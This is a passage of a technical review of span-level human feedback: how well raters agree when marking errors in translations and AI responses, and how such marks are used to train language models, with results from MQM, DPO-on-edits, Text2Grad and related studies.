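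More recent results suggest that agreement on spans is still limited. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared three rounds of MQM marks on the same long passages. F1 was 0.51 when any overlap counted as a match and 0.43 when measured by character. When raters also had to agree on severity, F1 was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. F1 for error-free passages was only 0.10, so raters hardly ever agreed that a long translation had no errors.

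Raters also disagreed about categories. F1 was 0.37 for mistranslations but 0.19 for awkward wording and 0.18 for grammar. Even agreement on a category can mean little if the category is vague. Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, tried MQM on translations between English and Arabic dialects. Their raters labelled 60% of errors as mistranslations, often because no other category fitted.

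Raters who agree poorly on spans can still reach the same overall conclusion. Klubička and colleagues' two raters counted 317 and 264 errors in the output of the weakest of three translation systems, and 178 and 132 in the output of the strongest, but both ranked all three systems in the same order. Averaging over many texts removes much of the noise, which helps a developer choose between systems but doesn't help one who wants to know what in a particular response influenced a particular rater.

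### Do the marks account for the score?

ESA raters both mark errors and give an overall score, so researchers can check one against the other. Kocmi and colleagues calculated a second score from each rater's marks with the MQM formula. They then compared both scores with those of the earlier MQM experts, using Kendall's correlation:

| ESA group | Rater's own overall score | Score calculated from the same rater's marks |
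| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.227 | 0.170 |
| Second | 0.250 | 0.236 |

The overall scores did better in both groups, even though the experts' own scores came from marks. The gap was smaller in the second group, which marked about twice as many errors. This may be because more complete marks leave less for the overall score to add, but two groups are not enough to be sure.

The formula causes some of the mismatch. Two major errors take 10 points off a translation's score, and repeating the same text with its errors takes off 20, though the quality is the same. A single mistake can also produce two marks. In one German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension", the wrong verb for "entered" also led to the wrong auxiliary verb, so the rater marked both words. An overall score avoids these problems and can include things that nobody marked. This is another reason to ask raters which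 output they prefer instead of calculating the preference from their marks.

### Reviewing earlier marks: better detection or anchoring?

One way to improve marks is to have someone review them. *MQM Re-Annotation* tested this with professional translators. Three people marked each document. One then reviewed their own marks, while the other two reviewed each other's. Some also reviewed marks made by software. None of them knew whose marks they were reviewing. For translations from Chinese to English, they made these changes, as a percentage of the earlier marks:

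| Source of the earlier marks | Deleted | Changed | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same rater | 10.9% | 7.8% | 30.1% |
| Another rater | 25.3% | 12.8% | 59.2% |
| Software | 28.7% | 23.3% | 173.8% |

Even people who reviewed their own work added many more marks than they deleted, which suggests that they had missed errors the first time.

Reviewing also increased agreement. Character F1 between two raters was 0.31 to 0.35 before the review, depending on the language and the pair of raters, and 0.36 to 0.39 after both had reviewed. Anchoring, where raters copy the marks they see, can't directly explain the increase. The study compared the rater who had reviewed their own marks with one of the two who had exchanged theirs, so neither had seen the other's marks.

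Some of the rise in F1 may come from raters marking more text, which raises F1 even by chance. If raters first marked 10% of the text and the share grew in line with the number of marks, the F1 expected by chance would rise from 0.10 to about 0.13. The actual rise for Chinese to English was about 0.05. Raters also agreed more often on which of two translations was better, with agreement rising from about 53% to about 57% for Chinese to English and from about 57% to 65% for English to German. So better detection is the more likely explanation for most of the improvement.

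Reviewers did sometimes anchor on the marks they were given, however. The researchers added false marks to one document in each language, labeling one or two randomly chosen words as a major error. Reviewers left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 24.8% in English to German. Most reviewers kept a smaller share, but one kept 78.8%. Marks made by software carry a similar risk. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* warns that raters may confirm a highlighted span that contains no error or overlook an error that the software didn't highlight.

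For AI responses, having a second rater review the first rater's marks works better for errors than for preferences. The second rater can find a false claim that the first one missed. But if a mark means "this is why I chose A", only the person who made the choice can sensibly revise it, because no one else can discover which sentence decided it.

### When the same rater answers again

Raters can't be expected to agree with each other more than they agree with themselves, unless the comparison averages over several people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that 68.0% of choices stayed the same after three days. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) for preferences first rated "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) for those first rated "slightly better", but with so few comparisons, the difference could be chance.

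Suppose that in each of these choices, a rater has a fixed probability of choosing the response they favour. That probability would have to be 80% to give 68% agreement, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two raters with the same tastes would then also agree only 68% of the time. The experts in Yan and colleagues' study agreed 62% of the time. Their task was different, but ordinary inconsistency could have caused most of their disagreement.

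To show that raters have different tastes, researchers therefore need to show that raters agree with themselves more than with each other. Kocmi and colleagues' results for ESA do not show this. Scores from the same rater two months apart correlated at 0.40, compared with 0.48 for scores from different groups.

Marks can be even less stable than scores. When Kocmi and colleagues' MQM raters returned after two months, only 29% of the errors they marked overlapped with one they had marked before, while 50% overlapped with one marked by the earlier experts. The experts had marked over six times as many errors, which made overlap with theirs much more likely, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the raters agreed with the experts more than with themselves.

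### Remedies and what they cost

Fixed units, such as sentences, remove most disagreements about boundaries. Klubička and colleagues asked only whether both raters had found the same type of error somewhere in a sentence, and kappa was 0.51. Earlier researchers who had compared individual words reported kappas between 0.25 and 0.34. Klubička and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because the calculations differ, and their raters had also discussed some difficult sentences. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), converting free spans to whole sentences barely changed unitized alpha, though it raised a form of F1 for three categories. However, a mark on a whole sentence doesn't show which part of it mattered.

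Sentences may also be too small for some faults. Al Sikaiti and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing*, had raters mark problems in academic papers' discussions of earlier research. Some were as small as a badly formatted citation, while others, such as a lack of connection between the works discussed, covered whole paragraphs:

| Problem | Cohen's kappa | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
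| Citation format | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Unsupported claim | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Poor connection between works | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| No link to the author's own argument | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Al Sikaiti and Kochmar calculated kappa word by word and F1 from overlapping spans. They explain that kappa is stricter about boundaries, which fits the third row, where raters found roughly the same paragraphs but set different boundaries. This difference in strictness doesn't explain why the order of the two scores is reversed for citation format. Only ten documents had marks from all the raters. If those were typical of the full dataset, they contained about three passages with poor connections, so one or two marks could have changed the result considerably.

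Training can help raters notice the same errors and use the labels consistently. Yan and colleagues had two experts per task mark ten groups of translations, then checked the results and asked the experts to revise their disagreements. They repeated this process before the main work, and two more experts later reviewed the marks. Span-level alpha averaged 0.56, compared with 0.46 and 0.50 for two earlier MQM datasets. The researchers credit their procedure, but the texts and most of the languages were also different. The procedure required four experts per task and staff to give feedback. When raters mark their preferences, training may teach them to report the trainer's tastes instead of their own.

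In an endorsement pass, researchers keep the original marks and ask people whether they stand by them. *VariErr NLI* (2024) used this method. Four people labelled how two sentences were related and explained their labels. Each person later approved or rejected every explanation, including their own. The researchers called a label an error only if the people who had given it rejected all their own explanations for it. If someone still supported their label, the researchers counted it as a legitimate difference, even if the others disagreed.

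For AI responses, each rater could see everyone's marks without names and say whether they had noticed the point, whether they agreed with it, and whether it had affected their choice. This would distinguish an oversight from a disagreement, which isn't possible from an unmarked span alone. If four raters each made five different marks, and each rater answered just one question about all 20, there would be 80 answers. At five seconds per answer, the total would be nearly seven minutes, not much less than one of CH-Wang and colleagues' raters spent on a whole comparison. Other people's marks could also persuade raters, so the list should include some false marks to measure how often raters approve marks indiscriminately.

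Adding raters makes the average marks more stable but doesn't make any one person's marks more reliable. If agreement between single raters is 0.3, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.56 for the average of three raters and 0.81 for the average of ten. The cost of marking rises in proportion to the number of raters. An average can also hide two groups with opposite tastes. If half the raters like "Enjoy your breakfast!" and half dislike it, the average will be close to zero, and adding raters will make that estimate more precise without revealing the split.

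### When disagreement is information

Whether a developer should try to reduce disagreement depends on what the raters are there to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community prefers. Finally, they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave.

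| Raters' role | What disagreement suggests | Is agreement a good check? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extending the developers' judgement | Someone has misjudged what the developers want | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | Someone is wrong | Yes |
| Evidence about preferences | People want different things | No |
| Authority | Representatives have voted differently | No |

Coyne places Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work in the first row because its stated goal was to produce summaries that the researchers judged to be good. InstructGPT, a later OpenAI project, tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. This screening makes sense if raters are standing in for the researchers, but a developer trying to learn what the public wants would lose some of the people whose views it needs.

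A single response can contain spans of several kinds. If two raters disagree about whether salt makes water boil faster, they can't both be right, so a developer should settle the question and correct the marks. Whether to include "Enjoy your breakfast!" has no correct answer. Coyne thinks developers are generally entitled to set a model's style themselves, and once they have, they can treat raters who ignore that decision as mistaken. If the aim is to find out what users like, a 60–40 split over the line is the finding, and the developer should record the percentages, not just the majority view.

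Coyne therefore recommends collecting judgements about different qualities separately, with different raters and instructions where necessary. Reason labels on span marks already partly separate these judgements. Researchers could calculate agreement for marks labelled "inaccurate" and report the spread of opinion for marks labelled "friendly", rather than combining both in one overall figure.

Instructions also affect agreement. Coyne argues that when raters are told to look for "helpful" responses, but not whose idea of helpfulness to apply, some follow what they think is company policy and others follow their own views. Their marks would then differ because they interpreted "helpful" differently.

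Checking whether raters agree with their own earlier marks is useful even where agreement between raters is the wrong test. If raters split over a friendly closing, they may form two groups with stable preferences, or they may have no view and would answer differently next week. A single round of marks can't distinguish these cases, so the developer has to ask some of the same raters again.

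## Training a model on span-level feedback

Span-level feedback can be useful for training even when raters disagree about which spans matter. A developer can penalize the marked words directly, train reward models to find similar faults in new text, or have a model rewrite the marked passages and train it to prefer the new versions. These methods have mostly worked for models that write text, but results are much more mixed for models that classify text.

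### Contrast examples from highlighted reviews

The idea is older than language-model assistants. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked people who labelled film reviews to highlight the evidence for each label as well. The researchers hoped that a classifier could then learn from fewer reviews. For each highlighted span they made a contrast example, which is the same review with that span removed. They then trained the classifier to be less sure of the label without the span:

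score(full review) − score(review without the span) ≥ μ

Here the score measures support for the correct label, and μ is a margin that the researchers choose. The left side is a leave-one-out effect on a classifier instead of on raters. Zaidan and colleagues trained the classifier to show this effect, whereas a removal test only measures it. The training significantly improved the classifier's performance, but this improvement doesn't show that the highlighted words led the person to choose the label.

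A classifier only has to recognize an opinion in existing text, but a generative model has to learn what to write. A developer therefore has to turn raters' marks into rewards, training pairs or changes to the loss.

### Separate rewards for separate errors

Wu and colleagues turned marks into rewards. They took questions with a long answer, had a small language model (T5-large) answer them from supplied passages, and asked raters to mark three types of error. A separate reward model learned to detect each type:

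| Type of error | Unit that gets a reward | Weight | Accuracy of the reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 0.3 | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 0.5 | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 | 70.9% |

The units follow from how well raters agreed. Two raters seldom marked exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, or part of a sentence an irrelevant one. For these two types, the reward is +1 if the model predicts no error in the unit and −1 if it predicts one. The third reward model compares whole answers, since missing information has no span of its own. During training, each reward arrives at the last token of its unit:

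reward at token t = Σ (weight of error type × reward for a unit ending at t) − drift penalty

The same raters also chose between answers, and the researchers trained a standard reward model on those choices. It predicted the preferred answer 57.2% of the time, little better than guessing. Much of the advantage of separate rewards may therefore come from asking raters clearer questions, whether or not they mark spans.

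People then compared the trained models' answers to 200 test questions. The model trained on marks made fewer errors of fact and relevance than the one trained on choices. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On overall quality, it won 30.5% of comparisons, lost 24.5% and tied the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training on marks therefore reduced the kinds of errors raters had marked, but the evidence that people preferred the answers overall is weak.

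A rater who marks a false date and a rambling aside hasn't indicated how much each should count, so the developer still has to decide how to weight each type of error. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that the factual reward model classified as error-free fell from 86% to 76%. Without any reward for relevance, the model copied long stretches of the passages, which made its answers very complete.

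Another of their experiments shows the benefit of giving rewards at the right place. The model had to continue a piece of text without becoming toxic, and all the rewards came from an existing toxicity detector, with no marks from raters. One version gave a single reward for the whole text. The other rewarded each sentence according to how much it lowered or raised the toxicity score of the text so far. These changes add up to the total change in the score, so the two versions differ only in where the reward arrives. The average worst-case toxicity was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one reward and 0.081 with a reward per sentence.

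### Rewriting the spans that raters disliked

CH-Wang and colleagues used marks to create better versions of a response:

1. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant and shop reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, answered each question twice with the source document in view.
2. Four raters marked spans they liked or disliked, ticked boxes to explain why, and chose the better response.
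3. The researchers gave Llama its own response with one rater's marks and reasons. Llama rewrote one disliked span per step, from left to right, and could adjust the words around it. A check on the size and place of each edit rejected sequences in which a step changed several places.
4. Each version was paired with the next one, and the later version counted as better.

This produced 277 sequences with a total of 1,303 steps, one step for each disliked span. Llama also received the 145 liked spans but was not instructed to change them.

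All four raters judged a shared set of 100 items. They agreed moderately on which response was better (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.47), but their agreement on spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because nobody asked the raters to mark everything, and a rater might well endorse another rater's mark. They did not show raters each other's marks to test this. Each sequence follows a single rater, so no rewrite mixes incompatible requests from different raters.

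To train on the pairs, the researchers used DPO (direct preference optimization) and related methods, which need no separate reward model. DPO minimizes

−log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, π₀ is the probability before training, and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly a change in probability counts. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again. A text's score is now β times the log of how much more probable it has become.

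People compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, making 263 comparisons in all. A GPT-4 judge compared answers to 138 prompts. The researchers converted both sets of results to Elo ratings, which chess players use:

| Training | Pairs | Elo from people | Elo from GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitating the final rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary pairs of responses | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
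| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, a sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Stepwise edits lead ordinary pairs by 169 points, which means winning about 73% of comparisons. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. Marking added so little time that even a small improvement would justify it.

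The stepwise method led full rewrites by 22 points, which means it won only 53% of the time. The interval for that lead runs from 52 points behind to 155 ahead, so the experiment does not show that the intermediate steps helped. A developer could ask for one complete rewrite instead. The number of pairs also seems to matter little, since training on all 1,303 steps scored only 14 points higher than training on 277 of them. The choice of edits may matter more. With 277 pairs each, training on a sample of steps beat training on first edits by 95 points when people judged the outputs and by 167 when GPT-4 did. The first edit always addresses the earliest disliked span, while the sample covers faults throughout the response.

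The comparison with ordinary pairs isn't quite fair, because the methods that used edits started from a version of Llama already trained to imitate the final rewrites, while training on ordinary pairs started from Llama itself. Imitation alone did not improve Llama (1377 against 1383), but it may have made the later training more effective.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that Llama wrote the improvements, with access to the source document, the reasons for every complaint and another chance to answer. Some of the gain might have appeared if Llama had revised its answers without any marks, or with marks on random spans. Until someone runs these comparisons, we can only attribute the gain to marking and rewriting together. CH-Wang and colleagues say that a language model could in principle supply the marks, but they hadn't yet tried it.

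### When two versions are almost the same

Training on edited pairs concentrates on the sentence that the rater criticized. Suppose a rater marks "Add salt so the water boils faster" as wrong, and a model replaces it with "Use a pan that is big enough". Everything before the edit is identical in both versions, so it cancels exactly in the DPO formula. The words after the edit are also identical, and the edit usually changes their probabilities little, so they have little effect on training. With an ordinary pair, every difference between the responses affects training.

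But near-identical pairs can also make DPO fail. Its loss falls as the gap between the two versions' log-probabilities grows, even if both versions become less probable. In an invented example, both start with a log-probability of −50, and after some training the better one is at −55 and the worse one at −70. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20, but the better version is now about 150 times less probable than it was. The probability has gone to other texts, which may be worse than either version. CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO on stepwise edits could end in "catastrophic degeneration". They tried four loss functions for each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. They kept DPO for ordinary pairs, but for every kind of edited pair they kept APO-down, one of several alternatives to DPO meant to cope with very similar texts.

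The later version in each pair is also only assumed to be better, because nobody compared the successive versions. CH-Wang and colleagues note that a response halfway through a sequence may be worse than the original because its style or purpose has become inconsistent. An edit can also change more than the fault it was meant to fix. In one of their examples, about a disappointed customer's review of a nacho restaurant, Llama replaced a short remark about generous toppings with two longer sentences about how toppings should be distributed. Training on that pair might teach the model to give more detail, or just to write more.

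Raters could test the assumption by comparing a sample of adjacent versions. The trained models' ratings suggest that the edits were good on average, but a developer could use the comparisons to remove bad edits.

### Error marks in the loss function

*Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model directly on the marks, with no reward model or rewriting. The method, Training with Annotations, is close to nostalgebraist's 2020 proposal. The researchers applied it to about 59,000 translations in which professionals had already marked the errors under the MQM scheme.

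The method makes the words before a translation's first error more probable, as in ordinary training, and makes marked errors less probable. Correct words after an error have no effect on training, because a model that avoids the error would never reach that point in the text.

For a marked span, the loss is

−w × log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the whole span given the text before it, and w is 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. The important choice is to use the probability of the whole span instead of penalizing each token. In the researchers' example, a translation has "a blessing in disguise" where the correct phrase is "a blessing in adversity". The model writes "disguise" as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". Only "dis" is a mistake, since "guise" is the natural way to finish the word.

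Suppose "dis" has a probability of 0.2 and "guise", after "dis", has a probability of 0.99. A separate penalty on each token would push about five times harder against "guise" than against "dis". A single penalty on the span's combined probability, 0.198, pushes about 80 times harder against "dis", because the push on each token's raw score is proportional to 1 minus that token's probability. Raters can therefore mark a whole word or phrase roughly, and training will push mainly against the part that was avoidable. This is useful because raters rarely agree on exact boundaries.

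The table shows errors as estimated by MetricX, an automatic measure on which lower is better. All the trained models also learned from human reference translations.

| Training | English to German | Chinese to English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| Imitating all translations | 3.16 | 4.09 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by total error score | 3.56 | 4.06 |
| Imitating only error-free translations | 2.95 | 4.00 |
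| Penalizing every translation that contains an error | 3.16 | 3.99 |
| Training with Annotations | 2.88 | 3.97 |

Training with Annotations was significantly better than all the alternatives for English-to-German translation. For Chinese to English, it was statistically tied with the method that penalizes whole translations, which uses only the fact that a translation contains an error somewhere.

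Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time, using the translations without the references. For English to German, the score started at 3.57, where lower is better. It fell to 3.49 when they left out the marked errors, to 3.33 when they penalized them, and to 2.94 when they also ignored the text after the first error. More than half of the improvement came from discarding text that contained no marked error, so knowing where the first error occurred was useful mainly for deciding where the model should stop imitating the translation. For Chinese to English, the last step made no difference.

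No people judged the new translations. MetricX had been trained on the same 2020 and 2021 error marks, but in German the method also scored highest on COMET, which had not been trained on them. Human error marks exist only for translations that someone has read. To mark new output, the researchers tried Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its marks had a character F1 of only 0.19 with those of professionals. Professionals in *MQM Re-Annotation* agreed with each other considerably better.

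### Turning written critiques into token rewards

A critique can explain what is wrong with a response without showing where the problem is. In *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model writes a critique and then quotes the good and poor spans that the critique refers to. Each token in a good span gets a reward of +1, each token in a poor span gets −1, and the rest get 0. PPO then trains the language model on these rewards.

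GPT-4o produced most of the examples from which the reward model learned. It had to reason about the response and write the critique before choosing spans. The table compares the result with PPO on a single reward per response:

| Task and measure | Single reward | Text2Grad | Text2Grad without the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, overlap with human-written ones (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.291 | 0.275 |
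| Programming, average share of problems solved | 62.5% | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| Open questions, AlpacaEval | 32.4 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

(The text of the paper gives the gain over PPO on summaries as 6.7 points of ROUGE-L. In its results table, 6.7 points is the gain over DPO, and the gain over PPO is 2.9.)

The last column shows that training on poorly chosen spans can make a model worse. In programming, the model trained on spans chosen without reasoning did worse than both the model trained on a single reward and Llama before this training, which solved 61.1%. ROUGE-L also fell, to 0.196, when the researchers had nearly every informative-looking token labelled (about 70% of all tokens), because many of the labels landed on verbs and function words that had little to do with quality.

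Even the better reward model often placed faults in different parts of the text than GPT-4o did. On open questions, only 46% of the tokens it labelled as poor had the same label from GPT-4o, and it labelled only 22% of GPT-4o's poor tokens as poor. People who checked 100 cases from each dataset accepted 82% to 94% of the spans, but approving a span that comes with a persuasive critique is easier than finding it independently.

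This method handles omissions poorly. In the paper's example, the critique says a summary leaves out a writer's worry that a manuscript will be rejected, but the spans labelled as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". The labelling instructions allow marking phrases that should be replaced by something more important, and these may qualify, but the training only makes them less likely, and the rewards don't indicate that the worry is missing.

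The total also grows with length. Every token in a good span adds a point, so a good idea expressed in twenty tokens scores twice as high as the same idea in ten. SCAR avoids this problem because its total is fixed.

Human feedback worked about as well as feedback from GPT-4o. On summaries, ROUGE-L was 0.286 with human feedback and 0.291 with GPT-4o's, both higher than with the single reward. ROUGE-L measures resemblance to a reference summary, so these scores are weak evidence of which source better reflects what readers like.

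### Correcting one token and letting the model continue

Raters can also fix the response themselves. In *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the rater reads until the first unsuitable token and replaces it, either by picking from the model's 20 most likely tokens or by typing something else. The tool deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the correction. In one example, a model describing a picture wrote "triangles". The rater chose "shapes" instead, read on, and later changed the beginning of "parallelogram" to "trapezoid".

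Each correction records a position, a rejected token and a better one, which is about as precise as attribution to a span can be. The rater never has to decide where a fault ends. If the response omits something, such as a warning, the rater can type the start of it where it belongs, and the model will finish it.

Yang and colleagues tested the tool with three raters and 21 prompts that asked for descriptions of images. At the median, raters took about half as long with the tool as they did editing by hand. The final text also stayed close to what the model would have written. Its perplexity, which is higher for text the model is less likely to write, was 0.9% above that of the model's own responses, compared with 36% for text edited by hand. In everyday use at the company that built the tool, the model generated 97.0% of the tokens in approved responses, while raters picked 2.1% from the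 list and typed 0.9%.

Agreement was better than for most free marking. When four people corrected the same responses, two of them made their first correction at the same token 31% of the time, against 0.2% expected by chance. When they chose the same token, they agreed on the replacement 69% of the time. The instruction probably helps, since "find the first token you can't accept" has fewer reasonable answers than "mark what you dislike".

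The main limitation is that nobody has yet shown that training on these corrections works better than training on ordinary preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a version of DPO for single tokens. Correction also suits responses with few mistakes, because a weak model's output would need a new correction every few words. Each correction removes the rest of the text, so raters never judge what came after the first mistake, including anything they might have liked.

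### Experiments in which marks helped little

Most attempts to improve classifiers with human marks have been less successful than the 2007 study. *What to Learn, and How* examines why, using three tasks in which a model decides whether a statement fits a text. In the standard approach, one network is trained to match people's marks by picking out the important words, and a second network decides from those words alone.

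| Task | Accuracy without marks | Standard training on marks | Best variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER (checking facts) | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| E-SNLI (relations between sentences) | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

Standard training on marks lowered accuracy in two of the three tasks. The variants in the last column did better, but they were the best of 72 versions for the first two tasks and the best of 36 for the third. The gain on the third task was not statistically significant.

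When the researchers gave an ordinary model only the marked words in MultiRC, its accuracy rose to 73.9%. This advantage disappeared once they removed about 40% of the marked words, but adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. The standard method found only 53% of the marked words, so the second network received too few of them. The best variant found 78% and also gave the second network the unmarked words. Ignoring the marks that had misled the model either made no difference or made the results worse.

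Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four small models on 14 versions of six classification tasks, adding a penalty when a model's attention differed from people's marks. The average result improved on 6 to 8 of the 14 versions, depending on the model. In total, it improved in 27 of 56 cases, about what chance would give. BERT gained 14% at recognizing arguments about unfamiliar topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones, but the other three models did not benefit from marks on unfamiliar topics.

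Kamp and colleagues found no reliable relationship between whether marks contain enough information to decide the label and how much they help a model. In a dataset on hate speech, models mostly did better with every word that any rater had marked than with only the words that all raters had marked. Disputed marks may therefore be worth keeping, which supports CH-Wang and colleagues' decision to keep them.

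Marked spans probably help more in training models to write than to classify because they add more information. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled texts can often learn which words matter from the labels alone, so marks may add little or interfere with cues it was already using successfully. To correct a model that has written a false sentence, feedback needs to identify the sentence as false and preferably supply a replacement. A single choice between two long responses provides very little of this information. The 2007 study also fits this explanation, since it aimed to make up for a shortage of labelled reviews.

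### Why marks can help without explaining a preference

None of the successful methods requires raters to know what caused their choice. Zaidan and Eisner (2008) make this explicit for film reviews in *Modeling Annotators*. They assume that there is a right set of word weights for telling positive reviews from negative ones, and that a person who knows these weights highlights words partly at random. The highlights are therefore noisy clues to the weights. A person who highlights "dreadful" gives the classifier correct information about that word, even if they had made up their mind from the title. *Modeling Annotators* reports significant gains in accuracy for each person whose highlights the researchers used.

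Marks can come from a program instead of a person. In *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010), highlights produced by a program helped a classifier as much as human ones, which surprised the researchers. Text2Grad also found similar results for GPT-4o and human feedback. A program has no access to the reasons behind a rater's choice, so its marks must help in some other way, such as by identifying words that are good evidence for the label.

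In the egg example, suppose a rater chooses response A because of "Enjoy your breakfast!" but marks only one sentence, the one about salt, as wrong. Training on the choice would reinforce both the closing and the mistake. If a model rewrites the marked sentence and the developer trains on the two versions of A, the closing has almost no influence because it appears in both. The trained model becomes more accurate even if the rater gave the wrong reason for the choice, or gave no reason.

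For the same reason, the model won't learn to say "Enjoy your breakfast!" from these pairs, even if most users would like it. Training on marks teaches the model what raters criticize or praise when asked to point to something, which can differ from what they would choose. Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with such a gap, since their model made clearly fewer of the marked errors but was not clearly preferred overall.

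These methods need valid criticism. Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg with a soft yolk, and a rater wrongly marks "Boil it for six minutes" as too short. A model may change six minutes to twelve, and training will then favour the answer that produces a hard-boiled egg. The many false marks in *Real-World Summarization* show that this is a practical risk. A developer who intends to train on marks should therefore check whether the criticisms are right and whether the rewrites fix the problems they identify, before checking whether the criticisms explain the original choice.
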